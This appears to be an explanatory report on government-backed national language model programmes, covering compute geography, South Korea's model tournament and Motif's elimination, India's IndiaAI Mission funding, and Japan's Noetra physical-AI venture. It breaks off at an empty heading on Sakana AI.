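# National and Regional Language Models Outside the United States

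## What national language models are and where frontier AI is built

A national language model is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, built or adapted with government backing to serve one country or region. Since 2023, governments from South Korea to Switzerland have paid for such models. The United States and China dominate the field. American companies build most frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. People disagree about how other countries should respond, especially the middle powers, which are countries other than the United States and China that have real resources and influence.

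### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are often pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To generate text, software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers (usually billions of them) set during training.

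Most of that training is pre-training. Developers start with random parameters and run a very large body of text through the model. At each token, the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, and its parameters encode grammar, facts and some ability to reason. It is still a poor assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question may well be another question. Fine-tuning shapes the model's behavior through a much shorter round of training on selected examples, such as questions with good answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training reinforces whatever led to the high-scoring ones.

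A.X K1, a Korean model from December 2025, shows the quantities involved. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the model's specifications. A consortium led by SK Telecom, a Korean telephone company, trained it on about 10 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, books, Korean PDFs and machine-generated text. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them, called the active parameters, for any one token. This design, a "mixture of experts", splits much of the network into blocks and sends each token through a few of them, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. Pre-training took about 73 days.

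A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per training token. For A.X K1, which has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, that gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute is a rough guide to a model's cost and a less reliable guide to its capability. Some AI laws impose duties when a model's training compute exceeds a set amount.

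Only specialised hardware can do this much arithmetic in a reasonable time. AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), do huge numbers of multiplications at once. The *Topic Overview* (2026) on chips by the research group Epoch AI reports that they cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand exceeds supply. SK Telecom started with 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips and ended with 1,536, so the chips alone are worth tens of millions of dollars. Supply also depends on very few companies. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power at over 60 percent, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

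SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch, starting from random values rather than another model's weights. A country can avoid most of the expense by adapting a base model that someone else has already trained. This works best if the base is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Developers can then continue the pre-training on large amounts of new text, for example in the national language, or go straight to fine-tuning. Taiwan's government-backed TAIDE team, for example, further trained Llama 2 and Llama 3, open-weight models from the American company Meta, on local texts in traditional Chinese and English. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, lists the cost at $7.4 million. The drawback of adaptation is that the new model inherits the original developer's choices of vocabulary and pre-training text, and the team adapting it often doesn't know what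 that text was.

Training a model from scratch may not make it more local. In Lawfare's other example, the United Arab Emirates trained its Falcon models from scratch, but primarily on English-language sources.

### What counts as sovereign AI

National models are one part of what governments call sovereign AI, meaning government-backed work to gain domestic control over AI computing power, models or data. Definitions of the term vary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares two. The World Economic Forum's is reducing reliance on foreign technology by developing a country's own, and IBM's is control of the technology by a nation or an organisation. Stanford HAI describes sovereignty as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about the AI systems in its jurisdiction. By that description, a government with good regulators and no model could be fairly sovereign.

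None of these definitions is plainly wrong, but the same project can count as sovereign under one and not under another. A ministry that runs a fine-tuned Llama on its own computers has gained control in IBM's sense but has hardly reduced its reliance on foreign developers. Policy researchers have mostly responded by treating sovereignty as a matter of degree. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) describes a spectrum of strategies "rather than literal autarky", and CSET argues for the phrase "partial sovereignty" because every real country mixes domestic and foreign parts. That description seems right, but it makes it harder to call a programme a failure, since almost any spending buys some degree of sovereignty.

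CNAS sorts the motives into four:

- **Security.** Governments want to protect sensitive data and to be sure of AI for defence and intelligence. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, for instance, is meant to keep official data inside the emirate. Chatham House, the London policy institute, regards national security as a pressing reason for most countries.
- **Economy.** The hope is for local investment, jobs and productivity. President Macron of France had this in mind in November 2025 when he asked for a European preference in public purchasing.
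- **Culture.** Models should handle local languages well and reflect local norms.
- **Autonomy.** Some governments see danger in depending on the United States or China at all, whatever the data or the language.

One project can have several of these motives. A.X K1's developers wrote that they wanted both to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models" and to capture Korean language and culture. CSET groups the motives differently, combining security and economy under "national interest" and adding soft power, so the division into four is only a convenience. The distinctions still matter for judging a programme, because different motives require different purchases. For example, a data centre that keeps health records in the country does not improve how well the model it hosts handles the local language.

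### Counting the projects

The fullest count comes from the CNAS index, which Pablo Chavez, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon first published in April 2026. To be included, a project needs government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic computing power, models or data. The index covers governments outside the United States and China, including regional ones such as Catalonia's. It excludes companies that build models without public money. It also excludes talent programmes, research funding and regulation, which CSET would count as parts of sovereign AI.

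One project met this test in January 2023. By June 2026, 184 did, in 67 countries and the European Union, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Infrastructure projects, such as data centres and supercomputers, make up 59 percent of the total, models 32 percent, and data projects, such as national training datasets, 9 percent. Infrastructure is becoming more common, and 80 percent of the 41 projects that began in the first half of 2026 involved it. The countries that joined the index this year are all lower- and middle-income, and include Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay.

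Better searching explains a little of the growth, but not enough to change the trend much. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), Chavez gave the April edition's total as 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. The August update added 45 projects, but only 41 were new that year, so at least four older projects must have been added late.

The bigger problem with the headline number is that every project counts equally. The University of Cape Town's shared computing centre, with a grant of about $4.2 million, counts as much as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud, a sum over 800 times larger. Projects still in development also count the same as working ones. Most countries have few projects, and 40 percent back only one.

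CNAS warns against reading its investment totals as money spent. They add up whatever governments and their partners have disclosed, which can be a roadmap, a statement of intent, a signed contract, a budget passed by a parliament or a bill already paid. CNAS cannot separate these because the source documents often don't make clear which one a figure is. The totals can also understate investment, because they leave out undisclosed budgets. A.X K1, one of the largest national models anywhere, adds nothing to South Korea's total for this reason. According to CNAS, the Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These shares are good evidence of who has announced the most, but weaker evidence of who has built the most.

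### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest estimate of where AI computing power is located, is dated 27 October 2026. It finds that since 2022, 72 percent of this computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China. The rest of the world has the remaining 18 percent or so. The estimate relies largely on customs records, which suit this industry because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan before shipping them. The American share is still rising, and was 78 percent for the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

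Some sources still use older figures. CNAS introduces its index by stating that 90 percent of the relevant computing power is in the United States and China, and CSET puts the US share at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. These figures match a May 2025 snapshot in which Epoch AI added up the performance of large GPU clusters. The two methods measure different things, so the drop in China's figure from 15 to 10 percent does not prove a decline.

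Even 18 percent overstates the rest of the world's position, because that figure is based on where chips are located, not who owns them. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies run data centres on several continents.

Governments elsewhere tend to own many small AI supercomputers. Stanford HAI counts 44 publicly backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia, up from 3 in 2018, against 41 in North America. Yet Epoch describes the roles of Germany, France and Japan in large AI clusters as marginal. An extension to France's Adastra supercomputer, listed in the CNAS index, has 112 AI chips, less than a tenth of the number SK Telecom used for one model.

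China is the second centre and the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier. DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Baidu, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI are the best known. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than five times as many as A.X K1.

These companies are short of chips because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones and China's own are not yet a full replacement. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei has still become the leading source of AI computing power inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That ranking is based on rated speed, which may overstate real performance, and Huawei took the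 lead after official Nvidia exports had paused. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) describes more than 60 very large AI data centres that are running or under construction, three of which are Chinese.

Smuggling makes all of this less certain. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

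Chinese AI investment is also low by American standards. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the about $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

China's best models are surprisingly close behind America's. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* of November 2026, puts the gap at six to nine months, despite an American advantage of roughly seven to one in computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper estimate and expects pressure from export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Middle powers might find China's example encouraging, but its tenth of the world's computing power is still far more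 than any one of them is likely to have, and its developers have had stronger American models to learn from.

Governments have responded to this map in four ways. South Korea and India are paying for models trained from scratch because they believe a country controls only what it can build. Japan is focusing on industry and robots, where its manufacturers already have an edge. Governments in Europe and Canada either pool public money or back a company, because they believe small, separate efforts cannot compete. Many others build on foreign models and spend what money they have on adapting and deploying them.

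## Training a national model from scratch: South Korea and India

South Korea and India pay companies and universities to train language models from scratch, although anyone can download a stronger Chinese model for free. They do this more for control than for quality.

Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) make the argument for training from scratch most forcefully in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They write that access to the best models depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government, and they expect it to become more restricted. Downloading an open-weight model solves only part of the problem. Licences are getting stricter, and a business that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3. A developer can also stop publishing its weights, and a bank or ministry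 that must keep its data in-house could then be stuck in 2028 with a model from 2027. Their remedy is to "pretrain your own model that runs on your own GPUs".

South Korea's science ministry also argues that training from scratch builds skill. In January 2026 Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that, to count as training from scratch, a team had to show that it had reset a model's weights and rebuilt them with its own data, "with such experience proven and verified", according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. A team that only fine-tunes can make a lot of progress without learning how to mix trillions of tokens of training text or keep a thousand chips busy for months. If good base models ever stopped appearing, that team would have to learn these skills before it could train its own.

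Training from scratch also lets a team change every part of the model. The Korean start-up Motif Technologies designed its own architecture, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and low-level chip code, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). A team that adapts Llama or Qwen inherits most of these choices.

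The worry about suppliers is prominent in India. In *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*, 김 (2026) reports that Abhishek Upperwal, chief executive of the start-up Soket AI, says a nation's autonomy depends on its ability to develop and control its own AI. Shaastra, a magazine from the technology institute IIT Madras, cites the American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's advanced models. This argument for domestic models does not extend to chips, however. SK Telecom, Motif and Soket all use Nvidia hardware, so each still has an American supplier that it would struggle to replace.

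More governments are choosing to train models from scratch. CNAS counted 21 such projects by June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. They make up about 40 percent of the model projects in its index, the highest share so far, and CNAS attributes the growth to fear of losing access to foreign providers. The market research firm Counterpoint finds a similar split in its own index, where 56 percent of national models adapt an existing one, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. South Korea has the largest share of the models trained from scratch, at 17 percent, followed by Japan at 11 percent.

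It is unclear whether the count has grown since the April edition. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez gave that edition's figures as 17 projects built from scratch and 4 that combined both methods. If the newer figure of 21 includes the combined projects, the count did not change. About two-thirds of these models are small, with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and CNAS places all of them far behind the frontier.

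### South Korea's tournament

The Korean government announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. The target was a model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's newest leading models. The science ministry set up a knockout competition instead of picking a national champion.

Fifteen consortia applied and ten passed a document review. In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI, the start-up Upstage and the cloud business of the internet company Naver. Kakao and KT, two of the country's best-known technology companies, were not among them. The ministry planned to judge the teams roughly every six months, drop one each time and move that team's resources to the others. The two teams left at the end of 2026 would scale up their models through 2027 with further public help.

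The government wanted to build an industry as well as a model, and the consortia reflect this. SK Telecom's included the game developer Krafton and the chip designer Rebellions. LG's included another chip designer, FuriosaAI, and Upstage's included several smaller AI start-ups. All five consortia proposed licences that would let other companies use their models commercially, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected*.

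The ministry promised the five a combined 200 billion won, about $150 million, mostly in kind:

- **Chips.** The government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams.
- **Data.** It set aside 10 billion won for shared datasets, including material from the National Archives and the statistics office, and 20 billion won for broadcast video. Kan and colleagues put the eventual data bill higher, at about $45 million, and add that each team got about $2 million to buy data of its own.
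- **Recruitment.** Each team could have about $1.4 million to hire researchers from abroad. Only Upstage took it.

Kan and colleagues estimate the whole project's budget at about $350 million, which they call "a rounding error" beside what American laboratories spend.

Each evaluation is scored out of 100: 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for a panel of outside experts and 25 for users. In the first round, the experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 specialist users, many of them start-up founders, tried websites built on the models. LG won with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, and got full marks from the users.

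As planned, the last-placed team, NC AI, left the competition. Unexpectedly, the ministry also disqualified Naver, because its model used vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family. An encoder is a separate network that turns an image or a sound into numbers that the language model can process along with text. The licence allowed Naver to use the encoders, but the ministry accepted only foreign designs and open-source tools, not foreign weights, even in an auxiliary part. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but it accepted the decision and did not try to rejoin.

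Whether this was reasonable depends on the reason for training from scratch. If the aim is control, the offence was minor, because Alibaba cannot recall files that Naver already holds under a free licence. The rule makes sense if the aim is to develop skill, since a team that borrows its encoders has not shown that it can train them. The timing is harder to defend because, according to Kan and colleagues, the government decided what teams could borrow only after the teams had submitted their models.

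### The removal of Motif

The ministry was one team short after losing two, so it reopened the competition to the earlier applicants and to other qualified companies. It picked Motif, a company of fewer than 30 people that had split off from the AI software firm Moreh in February 2025 and raised $17 million. Motif's first pre-trained model, from June 2025, had only 2.6 billion parameters.

All four teams published new models in July 2026. Motif 3, which cost about $15 million in computing including experiments, scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), a combined measure of general capability from an independent testing firm. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. Two days later it released the best and average marks for each part of the evaluation, which 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, reports:

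| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average | Best score | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAII benchmarks | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 | Motif |
| Korean state agency's benchmarks | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 | SK Telecom |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 | LG AI Research |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 | SK Telecom |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 | LG AI Research |

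These marks largely explain how Motif lost despite leading on the index. The ministry seems to have scaled the index directly, turning Motif's score of about 47 out of 100 into 11.9 out of 25. Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage on the index was therefore worth only about 2.5 points in the competition. The teams scored almost the same on the state agency's benchmarks, which include mathematics, safety and Korean. User scores differed most, with 5 points between first and fourth place, compared with 4 points on benchmarks and 2.4 among the experts. Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last with both the users and the experts.

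Ryu gave the ministry's reasons at a briefing that 안 (2026) reported for the news site iNews24 in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. He said Motif's technology was world-class but its model did less well on usability and practical use. He described the gaps as very small and would not call any single part decisive. He also said the public's marks had not affected the elimination. If so, the marks from 49 start-up heads and ten experts outweighed Motif's benchmark lead.

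Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects Upstage, SK Telecom, and LG AI* (2026) lists the strengths the experts saw in the three selected companies. Upstage planned to connect its model to the web portal Daum and was working with FuriosaAI to rely less on foreign chips. SK Telecom was already running its model in large commercial services. LG was building ties with international organisations. Apart from SK Telecom's lead in mathematics and Korean, most of these strengths come from the company and its partners, and a firm of under 30 people will seldom have them.

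Kan and colleagues call the result "baffling" because, in their experience, a ten-point gap on the index almost always reflects a step change in capability. They complain that outsiders don't know what tasks the users tried, that the users knew whose model they were using and may have favoured famous names, and that the experts gave marks under vague headings such as "future plans". They had also heard that reviewers feared Motif's technology might go abroad through foreign investors. This would be an odd objection, because the rules require every team to publish its technology.

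The ministry has a fair answer to part of the criticism. Kim Kyung-man, who heads its AI policy office, said that the extra weight on practical use served the project's purpose and that the teams had agreed to it before the ministry published it (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). So Motif knew the weights when it competed. But the teams' agreement does not help outsiders check the scores, and the critics look right about that.

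The teams were also suspected of tuning their models to the tests. *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토* (서, 2026) reports that AfterQuery, an American data company, had approached the teams around July, offering data and methods that would raise particular benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry left the matter out of the scoring. But Artificial Analysis sees only a model's outputs, so it could not establish what data a team had trained on.

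Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University made the most useful proposal for the next round. He would keep usability in the scoring but measure it with reproducible numbers, such as response time, running cost and how well the model works with the tools that AI agents use. He would also use the AAII only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the score, because otherwise the state would be spending its budget to raise its rank on a foreign leaderboard. 서 (2026) collected this and similar advice in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. In the same article, Ahn Kwang-seob of Sejong University said that the eliminated team's next six months would show whether the government really wanted to build an industry.

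The ministry rejected Motif's appeal in September and has offered the company only the right to apply for other programmes. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave the country to find money and chips. In early December, Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, received a medal for services to industry and promised a model that could replace Chinese AI, according to ZDNet Korea.

### India's many builders

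India is also paying for models trained from scratch, but it has spread its support over many teams. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, or $1.1 billion, over five years. The money covers chips, data and training for specialists as well as models. A call for model proposals in January 2025 drew 506 applications, and by August 2026 the government had accepted 20. The teams use a shared pool of GPUs, which numbered more than 45,000 by June 2026.

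The ambition is different too. When the government chose Soket and two others to follow the first winner, Sarvam AI, technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said they aimed "to be among the best in the world in their chosen fields" (Outlook Business, *Gan AI, Gnan AI, Soket AI Selected by Govt*).

The Indian government gave Sarvam the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months, through a subsidy of 987 million rupees (about $11 million). Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* describes the argument that soon followed over the terms. Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, asked why start-ups with private money were publishing their models while one with taxpayers' money kept its own closed. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar answered that the state was getting shares in the company in return for the chips. Sarvam nevertheless agreed to release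 its models under permissive licences.

Sarvam presented two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, around the time of the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. The larger one supports 22 Indian languages and runs in Sarvam's app, Indus. Middle East AI News calls it India's first "frontier model", but CNAS considers every model of this kind far behind the frontier. Sarvam has since partnered with the government of Tamil Nadu and IIT Madras to develop a research park around a 20-megawatt data centre, according to India's Press Information Bureau.

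The largest grant went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the technology institute IIT Bombay. It received 9.88 billion rupees ($112 million) to develop open multilingual models, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build* reports. Its model Param2 also appeared at the Delhi summit. ZenteiQ, at the small end of the scale, has two Dhīr models with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters that support English and ten Indian languages.

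Soket AI is the clearest example of how the funding works. The company has about 20 employees and began working on its own model in late 2022, but private investors wanted it to build applications on other people's models. Many told Upperwal that he was in the wrong field. In December 2026 Soket announced a $27 million funding round led by the IndiaAI Mission. The state provides $21 million of it: $17.6 million in computing, $1.8 million in data storage and only $1.6 million in cash. Sixty percent of the state's contribution will convert into shares, and the rest is a grant. Private investors, including Bajaj Finance, provide the other $6 million.

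Soket's share of the computing is 1,536 H100s for a year. SK Telecom finished training A.X K1 on the same number of chips, of a somewhat newer type, so India's method does not necessarily leave a small team short of hardware. Soket's first model, Eka-1, is much smaller than A.X K1. It has 26.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026). It focuses on mathematics, code, reasoning and agent tasks, and on 22 Indian languages plus about 20 others from developing countries, such as Burmese and Sinhala.

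Eka-1's final training run cost $2 million to $3 million, out of $10 million to $12 million for research and development as a whole. At least 70 percent of the money therefore went to other work, including earlier experiments. This supports the argument about skill, because a good part of what Soket paid for was learning how to train a model. The price of a final run, which developers like to mention, is also a poor guide to what a country has to spend.

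Soket is behind schedule on the open 120-billion-parameter model the government chose it to build, and now promises it for the first quarter of 2027. It wants to pass a trillion parameters later that year if it can raise more money. It hopes to sell to defence, banking and cybersecurity customers who distrust foreign models, but it had no paying customers at the start of December, according to CFi.CN's *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026). The private investors who turned Soket down may prove right, in which case the state's shares will be worth little.

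Under India's approach, officials do not have to drop a good model to meet a schedule, the kind of decision that ended Motif's run. But weak projects can continue for longer, and no single builder gets the resources for a serious attempt at the frontier.

### A frontier that moves faster than the programme

South Korea promised performance close to the frontier, but the frontier has since advanced. By August 2026 a team needed more than 57 points on the AAII to meet the 95 percent target, according to Money Today, and Motif, the best of the four, had 47. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked that month whether rules from a year and a half earlier could still suit a field that changes every three to six months. The main objection to public programmes of this kind is that by the time a government has written rules, held a competition and passed a budget, the target is out of date.

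Ryu has said his doubts began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The ministry consulted companies and experts until mid-June and concluded that the project was too small to serve as a response, according to *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"* (이, 2026). Splitting the chips among several teams added to the problem. Each of the three remaining teams is getting about 1,000 GPUs for the second half of 2026, which would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent, and Ryu does not believe support on this scale can produce a frontier model.

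The ministry has responded with a second programme, Frontier AI, which will concentrate money instead of dividing it. The government plans to invest about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), roughly ten times the budget of the whole tournament, in return for shares, and wants private investors to match it. According to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, the ministry's budget proposal included 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data and 25 billion won for talent. These items add up to almost exactly 4.7 trillion won, so they are probably the same money. Parliament passed the ministry's 2027 budget on 2 December, with a total of 9.4 trillion won for AI, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*.

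The tournament continues alongside Frontier AI. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are working until the end of January 2027, and the ministry expects to name the two finalists in mid-February instead of at the end of 2026. The ministry has had trouble explaining what the finalists will win. Ryu said at a briefing on 2 October that he was still considering how to support them, but that night the ministry promised in a statement to provide the final stage of support as originally planned. The finalists will have no automatic place in Frontier AI. Ryu wants it open to companies from outside the tournament, including start-ups, so Motif, which is no longer in the tournament, could in principle take part.

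Ryu has also lowered the target. He told reporters that competing on equal terms with American companies is unrealistic, but that public and private money together could produce a model comparable to China's best open ones. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) has the fullest account of the briefing. The Electronic Times' *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (2026) gives the aim as surpassing the Chinese models, but Ryu's aim of matching them is easier to believe.

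Even complete success would then give South Korea roughly what its companies can already download. In late September, Bae acknowledged that many Korean workplaces use Chinese open-weight models (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). The new programme would mostly provide a model of similar quality that no foreign developer can restrict or stop updating, and a team able to build the next one. That could well be worth $3.5 billion to a country with South Korea's industries. This case for the programme is easier to defend than the case for reaching the frontier, because a model can be useful in an emergency without being better than its competitors.

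Motif's result complicates the plan to concentrate the money. Kan and colleagues take it as evidence that a nearly state-of-the-art open model costs less than most people think, and is well within the budget of any major country. If a small team with 768 chips can get this far, a government might do better to fund several such teams for longer, somewhat as India does, than to put everything into one company. But scale may matter most in closing the remaining gap with the best Chinese models, and the companies and experts the ministry consulted agreed that it should concentrate its resources.

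Speed remains a problem either way. The ministry hopes to choose the recipient of the Frontier AI investment as early as February 2027, but the state is buying shares, so the Korea Development Bank has to examine the deal first. Ryu expects that to take considerable time.

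## Specialising in industry and robots: Japan

Japan plans to put more public money into one model developer than South Korea does, but for a narrower purpose. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda set up the developer, Noetra, to build AI for robots, factories and vehicles, which they call physical AI. According to Asia Times, Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI or other developers of advanced general models.

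The argument for specialising is mainly about data. Chatbot developers all train on much the same public text, so they compete largely on chips and money, and a middle power will usually lose. If a country's companies hold data that nobody else can get, its models could be the best in one field with far fewer chips.

Robotics looks like a good field to specialise in. A robot model takes in camera images and an instruction, and outputs movement. It learns from records of what a machine saw, what it did and what happened next, and the web contains very few of these. Much of the data has to come from machines at work, and Japan has many of the companies that build and use them. Ryosei Akazawa, the economy minister, also sees useful data in elderly care, disaster response and the decommissioning of the Fukushima nuclear plant. In an AFP interview carried by SpaceDaily, David Ha, chief executive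 of the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, gave a more practical reason for specialising. He said a new company that tries to build a gigantic general model will probably fail, "especially in Japan", where the resources to run data centres are scarce.

Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, adds that if a manufacturer's production line runs on a foreign model, the line could stop when a change in foreign law suddenly restricts that model. South Korea also worries about losing access to foreign models, but a stopped factory costs money immediately.

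The government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The government projects 10.5 trillion yen ($64.5 billion) of public and private investment in physical AI by then. In *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026), the research firm IDC expects sales of commercial humanoid robots in Japan to grow from 14.2 billion yen in 2027 to more than 47 billion in 2030. Noetra's subsidy is about 20 times the sales forecast for 2030, so it can only pay off if the models also work in industrial arms, vehicles and warehouses.

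### Noetra

The four companies' plans became public in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that they aimed to build a model with a trillion parameters. SoftBank and NEC would develop the model. Honda would be the first to use it, in self-driving vehicles, and Sony's role would be in robotics.

On 30 June the government chose a joint proposal from Noetra and AIST, a national research institute. Noetra is to receive 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) this fiscal year and about 1 trillion yen ($6.1 billion) over five years. The first year's funding is more than half the size of Japan's AI infrastructure market in 2025, based on IDC's figures.

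Forty-four companies and organisations, including the four founders, have invested in Noetra. The joint announcement, Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, lists robot makers such as Fanuc and Yaskawa, steel companies, banks, insurers, and the AI developers Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Toyota is not on the list. IDC describes the companies' stakes as modest and expects the companies to contribute mainly operational data and places to test the models.

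This fiscal year, which ends in March 2027, Noetra is starting work on a reasoning model intended to understand Japanese well and follow instructions. By fiscal 2028 it wants an "omni-modal" model that handles text, images, video and audio together. Its goal for fiscal 2030 is a model that understands physical properties, such as how objects are arranged in space, and can be used in real machines.

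The reasoning model doesn't fit well with the case for specialising, because it is a general Japanese language model, which several Japanese developers already have. The likely reason for it is that robots taking orders in Japanese need a language model, and Tamba's worry about foreign suppliers applies to that part too. IDC thinks this stage will show whether Noetra has the discipline to leave things out.

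For the later stages, Noetra plans a data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. That is about 18 times as many chips as SK Telecom used to finish A.X K1, and each one is much faster. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. Until then, Noetra will use computing from providers in Japan. According to IDC, the centre's theoretical performance will be at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, currently Japan's leading AI computing platform. *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (Stan, 2026) gives the new centre's power as 140 megawatts.

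Noetra will make its models available outside the company "in stages", depending on research progress and practical use. The announcement contains no licence terms and no commitment to publish weights, whereas South Korea requires all teams in its tournament to publish their technology.

### Japan's other developers

Most of Japan's other public support goes to language models. The economy ministry and its technology funding agency, NEDO, run GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge), which supports many Japanese developers, largely by subsidising their computing. The National Institute of Informatics coordinates LLM-jp, a project in which academics and companies train Japanese models from scratch and publish the results. In December 2024 LLM-jp released a model with about 172 billion parameters, along with its training data. It also builds tests of Japanese-language ability that commercial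 developers use.

Preferred Networks was specialising in industry long before Noetra existed. Two computer scientists from the University of Tokyo founded it in 2014, and it has since worked on car making, industrial robots, energy, drug discovery and logistics. In June 2026 it released a version of its own language model, PLaMo, for companies. This version reportedly costs less than half as much as comparable models from OpenAI and others. That month it also agreed to develop AI with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Japan's largest defence contractor, and drones are likely to be among the first products.

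Unlike most national model builders, Preferred Networks also designs chips. Its next generation of chips is due in 2027, and it plans to test them in robots with Toyota. The chips could make Japanese robots less dependent on Nvidia for running their models, but would not reduce Noetra's dependence on Nvidia for training them. The head of Preferred Networks leads Noetra's joint research, and engineers on loan from the company do much of the work. IDC considers Noetra's technical side sound because of their involvement, since few people in Japan have built a foundation model from scratch.

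### Sakana AI's change of course

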